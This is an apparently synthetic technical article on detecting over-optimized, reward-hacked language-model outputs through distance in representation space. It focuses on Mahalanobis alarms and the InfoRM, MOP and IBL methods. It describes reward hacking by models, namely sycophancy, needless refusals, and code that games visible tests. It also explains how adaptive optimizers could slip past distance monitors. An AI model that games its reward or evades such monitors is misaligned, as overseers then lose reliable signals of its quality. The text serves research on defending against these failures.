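# Detecting over-optimized AI outputs by their distance in representation space

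## What the alarm is meant to catch and how distance is measured

Over-optimization is the damage caused by optimizing an imperfect score too far. Developers rarely have a direct measure of how good a language model's answers are, so they use a substitute score, usually from a second model that imitates human judgment. At first, higher-scoring answers are also better, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Developers can't detect this change from the score alone, so researchers have looked for alarms that don't depend on it. One candidate measures how far a neural network's internal activations for each answer are from its activations for ordinary answers, and flags the distant ones.

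### Reward models and two ways to optimize against them

The stand-in is a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers then fit the reward model $r$ so that the probability

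$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

matches the choices people made. The quality behind the score is the *true reward*. Nobody observes it directly, and experiments approximate it with human raters, checkable answers or a stronger judge.

The *policy* is the model that writes the answers. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalize drift, so training maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the original one.

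KL divergence also measures distance, but between two policies' probability distributions over answers. The alarms discussed here compare a single answer with a set of other answers. A policy can move a long way in KL while its answers still look ordinary, for example if it always returns the same ordinary answer.

### Why a search for high scores finds errors

The simplest explanation comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-N. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner ranked first because of a scoring error. An output that the reward model scores far above its true reward is called an *exploit*.

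An error in the score does harm only where it changes which outputs are selected. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the limiting case of a score equal to true reward plus a constant. Every score is then wrong by the same amount, so the outputs are still ranked correctly and best-of-N does no damage.

The measurement of over-optimization goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers supplied the data for training and validating smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the small models and watched the large model's score. With $d$ for the square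 root of the KL divergence from the original policy, true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and a larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$, so the fall starts at a greater distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at N = 60,000.

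Independent, normally distributed noise in the score would make true reward lag behind the score, but would not make it fall. Suppose the score is true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of score brings on average $\text{Var}(X)/(\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward. This is half a point when the variances are equal, and it is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to optimization moving the answers out of the range on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy goes on to lengths where this is false.

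This explanation makes a distance alarm plausible because it places the exploits in unfamiliar regions of representation space, but it is an inference from the shape of a curve. Gao and colleagues note that less well-behaved noise could also break their formula, and such noise need not occur in unusual regions.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same curve with a newer kind of reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on medical questions. A cheap language model, gpt-4o-mini, checked each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, claude-sonnet-4-6, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The stronger judge's score, used as the estimate of true reward, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined.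 The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel run on science questions, true reward fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would only shift its curve up or down, not change its shape. A bias that changes along with the policy could change the shape, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of template scaffolding, with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

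Lambert's online textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned from data that were too narrow, while an over-optimized model has relied too heavily on an outside signal and may keep scoring well on that signal even on new prompts.

### From an output to a distance

As a network processes an answer, each layer computes a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The answer's *representation* is one of these lists, usually from one of the last layers. InfoRM, for instance, is a reward-modelling method that treats outliers in the reward model's own representation as possible exploits. The *reference set* is the collection of ordinary outputs whose representations define what counts as near. The reward model's training answers would be the natural choice, since human labels support its scores on those answers. *From Curiosity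 to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead uses fresh samples from the unoptimized policy, which are easier to obtain.

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between a new representation $z$ and the mean $\mu$ of the reference set, $\|z-\mu\|$. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Neither accounts for how the reference set is spread around its mean, which in most networks differs greatly by direction.

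Mahalanobis distance does. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference set, then

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

To compute the distance, we measure how many standard deviations the point is from the mean along each of the cloud's principal axes, square these numbers, add them and take the square root. Many papers skip the root and call the squared value the distance.

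A two-dimensional cloud of points, normally distributed around zero with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, forms a long thin streak. The point (2, 0) has $D^2 = 4/4 = 1$, so $D = 1$. The point (0, 0.5) has $D^2 = 0.25/0.01 = 25$, so $D = 5$. In Euclidean terms, (2, 0) is four times as far from the centre, but it lies well inside the streak, while (0, 0.5) is five standard deviations off to the side.

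For a two-dimensional normal distribution, an alarm threshold of $-2\ln 0.01 = 9.21$ on the squared distance flags 1% of ordinary points. This threshold flags (0, 0.5) and passes (2, 0), because a point can lie about 6.07 units from the center along the first axis without being flagged, but only 0.30 along the second.

The example makes the method look better than it would in practice because it assumes the covariance is known. If a small reference sample gave an estimate of 0.04 for the second variance instead of 0.01, the squared distance of (0, 0.5) would be 6.25 and the alarm would not go off. Directions with little variance carry most of the signal, and their variances are the easiest to misestimate. When a few directions hold nearly all the variance, the inverse of $\Sigma$ also becomes numerically unstable. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) handles this by scaling every representation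 to length one and adding a small constant, $10^{-5}$, to each diagonal entry before inverting.

A different problem arises in high dimensions, where ordinary variation in the other directions can hide an unusual value in one. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical point in a normal cloud has a squared distance of about 1,000, and the 1% threshold is about 1,107. An otherwise typical output would have to deviate by roughly ten standard deviations in a single direction to cross that threshold, compared with about three in two dimensions.

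Measuring Mahalanobis distance on a network's internal features comes from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fitted one mean per class with a shared covariance and scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlike the training data. Answers to prompts do not come in classes, but that seems to matter little, because *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a single mean and covariance for all images detected OOD inputs about as well as separate class means.

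Real features may not form a normal cloud. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined a strong image classifier and found that the lengths of its feature vectors varied much more than a normal fit allows. Images with short vectors got low distances whether they belonged or not, so single-colour pictures often went undetected. Scaling all vectors to length one consistently improved detection across 44 models.

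Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that the reference set has a particular shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale the representations to length one and measure the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th closest member of the reference set, with $k = 50$ in one of their main tests. If ordinary outputs lie on a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle. A point at that mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but it is a full radius away from its nearest neighbours.

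Another method is to estimate the probability density of the reference set and flag outputs where it is low. With a normal density, this ranks outputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does, because the negative log density is half of $D^2$ plus a constant. More flexible densities have a poor record. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that the likelihoods of deep generative models are not enough by themselves to identify inputs like the training set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the mistake of assuming that typical samples lie where the density is highest. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it.

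Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that even a flawless density can rank the same points differently after an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information. Stretching a region, for example, lowers its density. Distances have a similar weakness, since rescaling one axis changes Euclidean distances. A refitted Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, but not by a nonlinear one. Successive layers of a network are related by nonlinear transformations, so an output that is far away in one layer may be near in the next.

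Prediction error can measure distance without fitting a cloud. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced a version of this method to steer learning agents toward unfamiliar situations. One network stays fixed, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. If the second network predicts badly on an input, that input is probably new. Yu and colleagues use a layer of the reward model as the fixed target and the squared error as the distance score. The method works only if the predictor stays inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs, since a predictor that matched its target on every input would always give a score of zero.

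### What "distance from the manifold" means

People who discuss these alarms often describe exploits as lying "off the manifold". The phrase comes from the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that data with many coordinates lie on or near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that $d$ numbers are enough, at least locally, to describe points that have $p > d$ coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, the manifold is the first axis, and spread along the second axis is only its thickness. A point's distance from the manifold is the length of the shortest line between them, which is 0 for (2, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 0.5).

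The surface has to be estimated from a finite sample of points near it. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) reviews how fast the best possible estimate improves as the sample grows. With $n$ samples and a surface of dimension $d$, its worst-case error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many samples when $d = 4$ and 2,048 times as many when $d = 20$. The constants in such guarantees depend on how sharply the surface bends and how close it comes to touching itself, and finding either would require knowing the surface already.

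Without those side conditions, assuming that ordinary outputs lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface tells us almost nothing about the distances between them. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, can then be placed on some smooth two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion.

Evidence for the manifold hypothesis in language models is mixed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports low-dimensional structure in the layers that process words in context, but cites statistical tests in which the raw word-piece vectors at the input violate the hypothesis. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) approximates distances along a manifold from steps between neighbouring points, and warns that one false link between distant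 regions can cause enormous errors. Any working alarm therefore measures distance from an estimate of the manifold, and that estimate contains errors. An optimizer that can find the reward model's errors might also find errors in the estimate.

### False alarms and base rates

The *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary outputs that the alarm flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of exploits that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen exploit has a higher distance score than a randomly chosen ordinary output. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

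Papers on image detectors often reverse these terms and count ordinary inputs as the positives. Their "FPR95" is the share of foreign inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, the average FPR95 was 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. In the terms used here, those are detection rates of about 71% and 62% at a 5% false positive rate. The results varied widely with the type of foreign image. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house-number photographs and 84% of pictures of places, while nearest neighbours accepted 28% and 48%.

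When exploits are rare, an alarm with good detection and false positive rates can still flag mostly ordinary outputs. Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are exploits. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the alarm flags 90 exploits and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary outputs, so only about one flagged output in twelve is an exploit. For half of the flagged outputs to be exploits, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common exploits are. If the distance scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this alarm has an AUROC of about 0.995.

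Over-optimization can also make exploits common. If 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs are exploits, the same alarm gives 4,500 true alarms and 950 false ones. So a detector that is nearly useless for picking out single bad answers from a healthy policy may still be good at showing that a training run has gone wrong.

### Tripwires, penalties and optimizers that adapt

A distance score can serve in two ways. As a *tripwire* it stays outside the reward: people read it, and may stop a run or inspect an answer because of it, but the optimizer gains nothing by lowering it. As a *distance penalty* it enters the reward. Yu and colleagues, for example, have best-of-N choose the candidate with the highest value of

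$$r(z) - \lambda\, a(z),$$

where $a$ is the distance score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A penalty needs no threshold and no reviewer, and it acts on every output. It also pays the optimizer for any change that lowers $a$, including changes that leave the exploit intact.

The two uses can be hard to separate in practice. A team that restarts every run that triggers the alarm, and keeps the first that doesn't, is using the alarm to select runs. Wahi makes the same point about held-out tests, where even summary results leak information once developers repeatedly use them to choose which version to keep or when to stop training.

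An *oblivious* optimizer does not take the detector into account, so its exploits occur wherever the reward model has errors. An *adaptive* optimizer also optimizes for a low distance score. This requires no intention, so any optimizer subject to a distance penalty is adaptive. So is a human attacker who knows the detector and searches for inputs that pass it, as researchers have done with image detectors. Results from oblivious optimizers do not automatically carry over to adaptive ones. Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Wahi considers it an open question how well warning scores identify the outputs that an adaptive optimizer favors.

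The case for distance alarms rests on the claims that exploits lie far from the reference set and that an optimizer cannot bring them near it without either losing most of the extra score or searching for much longer.

Neither claim is true by definition. Wahi constructs an example with five possible outputs. The most common one makes up half of what the starting policy produces and has a score of 0.90 but a true reward of 0. Best-of-N concentrates on that output, so true reward falls from the start. A distance alarm would not go off, because the same output makes up half of the reference set.

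The streak with variances 4 and 0.01 shows that the detector's usefulness against an adaptive optimizer depends on the direction of the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates outputs in proportion to their second coordinate, the optimizer has to stop at 0.30 or set off the alarm. If it overrates them in proportion to their first coordinate instead, the optimizer can gain twenty times as much from the error while staying within the threshold.

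## InfoRM: reward-hacked responses as outliers in a reward model's representation

A Mahalanobis alarm works best on exploits that differ from ordinary outputs in directions where ordinary outputs vary little. With a standard reward model, developers don't control which directions those are. InfoRM is a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector containing little besides what predicts human preference. Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *InfoRM* (2024) and noticed that bad answers from over-optimized policies tended to be outliers among these vectors. Miao, Ding and colleagues turned this observation into a statistical alarm and a distance penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025).

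### Keeping what predicts the preference

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the text that the reward model reads, $S$ its representation of that text, and $Y$ the label recording which of two answers people chose. InfoRM's training objective is

$$\max \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term favors representations that predict the label. The second penalizes any further information about the text, with weight $\beta$. Suppose people prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long. If a model already represents detail, representing length as well would improve its predictions little and increase the penalty. The bottleneck is meant to remove length bias this way, and policies trained on InfoRM did write shorter answers. But nothing in the objective identifies which feature people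 cared about. If length took much less information to represent than detail, the same objective could keep length and drop detail.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimize a bound. For each answer, a language model with an extra output layer produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of $K$ coordinates, where $K$ is 128 or 256. The answer's latent vector has coordinates $s_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$, with fresh normal noise $\epsilon_i$, and a small network turns this vector into the score. Training maximizes the log-probability of the human choices minus $\beta$ times

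$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln \sigma_i^2\right),$$

which is the KL divergence between the answer's latent distribution and a standard normal one. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, but it contains only noise. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 costs 2.32. At $\beta = 0.1$ that takes 0.23 off the objective, so training keeps such a coordinate only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

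The compression seems to improve the reward model. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues ran simulations in which a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the humans, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and they reversed a quarter of its labels. When they optimized a policy against a standard reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, true reward fell late in training while the reward model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising. In the 2025 tests on Llama2-7B, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on familiar helpfulness comparisons (73.7% against 73.6%) and more accurate on RewardBench, an unfamiliar benchmark (68.7% against 64.9%).

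### From latent vectors to a share of outliers

The reference set consists of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues compute the alarm in four steps.

1. Compute the latent vectors of the reference responses and estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Compute the latent vector $s$ of each response from the policy in training, and its squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ from $\mu$.
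3. Convert $D^2$ into a p-value. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in $K$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom, and the p-value is the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least this far out.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. This is the *Mahalanobis outlier probability*, or MOP.

With $K = 128$, the 1% threshold on $D^2$ is about 168, and an otherwise typical response has to deviate by about 6.4 standard deviations in one direction to cross it. In an uncompressed Llama2-7B layer, which has 4,096 dimensions, it would have to deviate by about 14.6. A short latent vector therefore makes the test more sensitive, regardless of what information the bottleneck keeps.

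MOP replaced the *cluster separation index*, which Miao and colleagues used in the 2024 paper. They grouped the policy's responses into clusters, multiplied the number of responses in each cluster by the Euclidean distance from its center to the nearest reference response, and added up the results. If 950 responses form a cluster 0.1 units from its nearest reference response and 50 form another 8 units away, the index is 95 + 400 = 495. On one set of helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 when the policy was trained on a standard reward model. But doubling the batch roughly doubles the index, and a developer can't tell whether 495 is high without seeing earlier values. MOP, by contrast, should be near 1% for any batch of ordinary responses.

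### Why a batch is easier to judge than a single response

When the false-alarm rate is known, the number of flags in a batch can reveal hacking even if nobody can tell which responses are hacked. The 1% threshold flags an average of 10 in 1,000 ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$. A batch with 30 flags is more than six standard deviations above that average, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the threshold catches 90% of exploits, 22 exploits among the 1,000 responses would produce about 30 flags. About ten of the flagged responses would be ordinary, and someone would have to read all 30 to find out which.

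This calculation assumes that 1% of ordinary responses cross the threshold. If the true rate is 2%, a batch with no hacking has 20 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 30 flags are only 2.3 standard deviations too many. The problem is worse in larger batches. 100,000 ordinary responses would produce about 2,000 flags instead of 1,000, which is 32 standard deviations too many even with no hacking. Developers can guard against this by counting the flags in a second batch from the starting policy that they did not use to estimate the mean and covariance.

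Even a well-calibrated batch alarm responds to any change in the outputs, good or bad. MOP could also rise if reinforcement learning led the policy to use a better format that the starting policy rarely used. The alarm is therefore useful only if good responses stay near the reference set as the policy improves.

### What the experiments found

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on chatbot conversations to get the starting policies. They then trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and optimized the policies on an equal mix of prompts from both sets. To see how the trained policies behaved, they collected responses to prompts from 15 datasets, including questions with false premises, everyday reasoning problems and safety tests. The datasets only supplied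 prompts for these policies, so agreement across all 15 is weaker evidence than 15 independent experiments would be.

These runs have no simulated human whose score could stand in for true reward, so Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In one example, the policy answered a question about soil for cacti and then explained how to move a succulent outdoors.

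Across the four models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay much farther from the reference mean than the other responses from the same trained policies. Those other responses stayed close to the reference set, which suggests that ordinary improvement did not turn responses into outliers. During training on a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply.

Miao and colleagues present the rise in MOP as accurate detection because it coincides with outliers appearing in two-dimensional maps of the latent space. This check is partly circular, since MOP is a count of outliers in the same space. Better support comes from GPT-4's comparisons of the trained policies with their starting policies, in which the win rate of the policies trained on a standard reward model also fell markedly in the later stages. The evidence that hacked responses are farther out consists of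 histograms and maps, without an AUROC or a detection rate at the 1% threshold, so it can't be used to estimate how many hacked responses a reviewer would miss by reading only the flagged ones.

On Llama2-7B with general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. Under Euclidean distance the groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was near zero for nearly all responses. This pattern would be expected if hacked responses deviate in directions where ordinary ones barely vary.

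Suppose 10 of the 128 latent coordinates have a standard deviation of 3 and the other 118 have a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary response's squared Euclidean distance from the mean is then about 95, give or take 40. A hacked response that shifts by 1 unit in five of the narrow coordinates adds only 5 to this, too little to distinguish it from ordinary variation. But each of those shifts is five standard deviations, so together they add 125 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which ordinarily varies by only about 16.

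The earlier cluster index also used Euclidean distance, but from a cluster's center to the nearest reference response, whereas this comparison uses the distance from each response to the reference mean. The index's apparent success therefore doesn't contradict this comparison.

In a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. Some hacked responses were outliers, but so were many responses that were not hacked. Miao and colleagues conclude that outliers can be used to detect hacking only in InfoRM's latent space, because a standard representation also holds a lot of information unrelated to preference.

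That conclusion rests on two-dimensional maps, which preserve which points are neighbors much better than how far apart distant points are. It is also unclear whether the effect comes from InfoRM's penalty on information or simply from its short vector. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were outliers at every setting they tried, including $\beta = 0.0001$, where the penalty has almost no weight, so the short vector may account for more of the effect than the theory suggests. The natural comparison would be a standard reward model with a 128-number layer and no penalty.

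### Stopping a run and choosing settings

The cleanest use of MOP is to decide when to stop training a policy against a different reward model, with InfoRM used only for measurement. Miao and colleagues tried this on Llama2-7B with a standard reward model. In comparisons against the starting policy, the stopped policy did much better than the one trained to the end, and it also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared whole responses, so the gain does not depend on the labels for hacking. But any rule that stops near the peak would produce a similar gain, and neither comparison tests whether MOP finds the peak better than a fixed number of steps would.

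Miao and colleagues had specified a stopping rule for the older cluster index, which ends training when the latest change in the index exceeds ten times the average of all previous changes. If the index has been moving by about 5 per evaluation, a jump of 60 ends the run. A policy that drifts away steadily would never trigger this rule, because the ratio stays at 1 when every change is the same size. The rule also reacts only after the jump. They list this delay as a limitation, along with the need to generate and process test responses during training.

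MOP can also help choose InfoRM's settings when InfoRM supplies the reward. With $\beta$ below 0.1, MOP rose sharply late in training, and from 0.1 upward it stayed low. MOP can therefore reveal when $\beta$ gives too little compression, but not when it gives too much. In the 2024 experiments on harmlessness prompts, the policy's win rate against its starting point, excluding ties, fell from 75.8% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 54.6% at $\beta = 2$. A reward model that discards too much information can't improve the policy much, even if the policy stays close to the reference set.

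### The distance penalty

Miao and colleagues also put the distance into the reward. Their penalty, called *information bottleneck latent regularization* or IBL, changes the quantity that the policy maximizes to

$$r(x) - \gamma\, D(x),$$

where $D$ is the unsquared Mahalanobis distance of response $x$ from the reference mean. They recommend $\gamma = 0.1$. With a 128-dimensional latent vector, an ordinary response has a distance of about 11.3 and loses 1.13 points. A response right at MOP's 1% threshold loses only 0.17 points more than that, while a response at a distance of 30 loses about 1.9 points more. The penalty is thus mild near the threshold and becomes a real deterrent only for extreme outliers.

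The usual KL penalty uses the probabilities of individual words, so it heavily penalizes a rewording that the starting policy would rarely have produced, even if the meaning and quality are the same. Under IBL, a rewording adds no penalty as long as the latent vector stays at the same distance. Miao and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy more room to improve.

GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders to offset any bias toward the first answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that policies trained on InfoRM with IBL won, tied and lost.

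| Model | Prompts | Against InfoRM with no penalty | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpfulness | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| Llama2-7B | Harmlessness | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Helpfulness | 25.8 / 53.4 / 20.8 | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Harmlessness | 43.6 / 38.5 / 17.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |

On helpfulness prompts, IBL barely beat having no penalty and easily beat KL. On harmlessness prompts, its lead over no penalty was large and its lead over KL was small. InfoRM alone had already eliminated visible hacking on helpfulness prompts, so a penalty had little left to fix, and KL mainly limited the policy's improvement. On harmlessness prompts some hacking remained, mostly excessive refusals, and both penalties seem to have reduced it. IBL is therefore better than KL mostly because it does less harm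 where no penalty is needed, and only slightly because it suppresses hacking better.

Another training run supports this reading. It used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which lowers the risk of hacking. On harmlessness prompts, IBL's lead over training with no penalty shrank to 28.5% wins and 19.8% losses.

InfoRM also lost some comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM without a penalty won 29.7% of the harmlessness comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. Adding IBL reversed this, with 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. On these prompts, having either penalty mattered more than having the bottleneck.

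### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Pessimistic reinforcement learning maximizes the lowest reward that is still consistent with the data, instead of the best estimate. Miao and colleagues argue that IBL is equivalent to it. Suppose true reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ of an answer's latent coordinates $h$, and training estimates the weights as $\hat\theta$. With a finite number of human comparisons, other weights remain plausible, namely those with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta) \le B$ for some constant $B$. The lowest reward that any plausible weights give the answer is

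$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}.$$

If $h$ is measured from the reference mean, the second term is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, because human comparisons provide little information about a weight when the answers hardly differ in the corresponding coordinate. For the two-dimensional cloud with variances 4 and 0.01, the term is $0.5\sqrt{B}$ one unit from the mean along the wide axis and $10\sqrt{B}$ one unit away along the narrow axis.

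The derivation explains why distance might track errors in the score, but its assumptions don't match the experiments. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum, whereas InfoRM computes it with a small nonlinear network. It also assumes that the compared answers came from the starting policy, so that the two covariance matrices agree up to a factor, but the experiments used comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, whose answers other models had written. Finally, it treats the preferred and rejected answers as independent, although both respond to the same prompt.

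A further gap in the mathematics is that Miao and colleagues treat the worst case of the average reward as equal to the average of the worst cases, which it usually isn't. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one at +3 and the other at −3 on an axis with variance 1. Any single error in the weight raises one answer's reward as much as it lowers the other's, so the worst-case average includes no penalty. IBL uses a different worst-case weight for each answer and penalizes each by $3\sqrt{B}$, so it is more cautious than the objective the derivation starts from.

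Even when the assumptions hold, the penalty covers only errors caused by having too few comparisons. If human raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the estimated weights will include that preference no matter how much data there is, and the penalty will not correct the resulting reward for confident wrong answers. AdvPO, which also uses a reward model's representation, starts from a similar bound on reward error.

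### Calibration

The published formula for MOP leaves out two steps that Miao and colleagues describe in footnotes. Both affect what the 1% threshold means.

The method first removes responses that lie too far out, so that the reference set is approximately normal. This stabilizes the covariance estimate, but the removed responses are ordinary too. Suppose the filter removes 3% of the reference responses, and all of them lie beyond the final threshold. Similar responses will keep appearing after training begins, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about 30 flags from this source alone. In the earlier example, 30 flags looked like overwhelming evidence of hacking. The low MOP values early in training suggest that the real effect was smaller. Comparing MOP with its early level protects a developer better than relying on the theoretical 1%.

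In the second step, Miao and colleagues apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors because it makes hacked responses stand out more. If the mapping changes the number of dimensions, the threshold changes too. If they fitted the mapping to reference and new responses together, the position of a reference response would depend on the batch under test, and the chi-squared calculation would no longer hold exactly. It is also somewhat unclear how much of the separation comes from the bottleneck and how much from the mapping.

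### Exploits that the labels leave out

Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text are real failures that are easy to notice. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same labelling method to test a much simpler signal. They added up the absolute values of the activations entering the policy's final layer and subtracted the same sum for the activations leaving it. Hacked responses also had unusually high values on this measure in three language models.

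Miao and colleagues also penalized changes in this number while training on a standard reward model. The resulting Llama3-8B policy beat one trained on InfoRM without a penalty, winning 48% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and losing 20%. If one number from the policy's last layer is enough to identify these responses, then identifying them is a fairly easy test, and a detector that passes it may still miss subtler exploits.

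In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, another group (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested InfoRM on other exploits, measuring sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with InfoRM as the reward model raised it to 43.7%. Average length rose from 142 tokens to 341 with ordinary training and to 206 with InfoRM. The rate of gaming the tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with ordinary training and to 36.1% with InfoRM.

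InfoRM thus prevented about 70% of the increase in sycophancy and length, but only about 40% of the increase in test gaming. These experiments tested the reward model, not MOP or IBL, so they don't show where the remaining exploits lie in the latent space.

The sycophancy figures point to a weakness in any alarm that uses the starting policy as its reference. About a third of the starting policy's answers to these questions were already sycophantic. In a reference set built from similar questions, sycophantic answers would be too common to count as outliers, so their share could double without any of them crossing the threshold. This is a realistic version of Wahi's example, in which the exploit is also the most common ordinary output.

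InfoRM's compression removes irrelevant variation that would hide some exploits, but it can also remove the evidence of others. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If human raters could not tell such proofs apart, the difference between them would not help predict preferences, and InfoRM's objective would favor discarding it. The two proofs could then have nearly the same latent vector, and no distance computed from it could separate them.

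### Low distances after training against the distance

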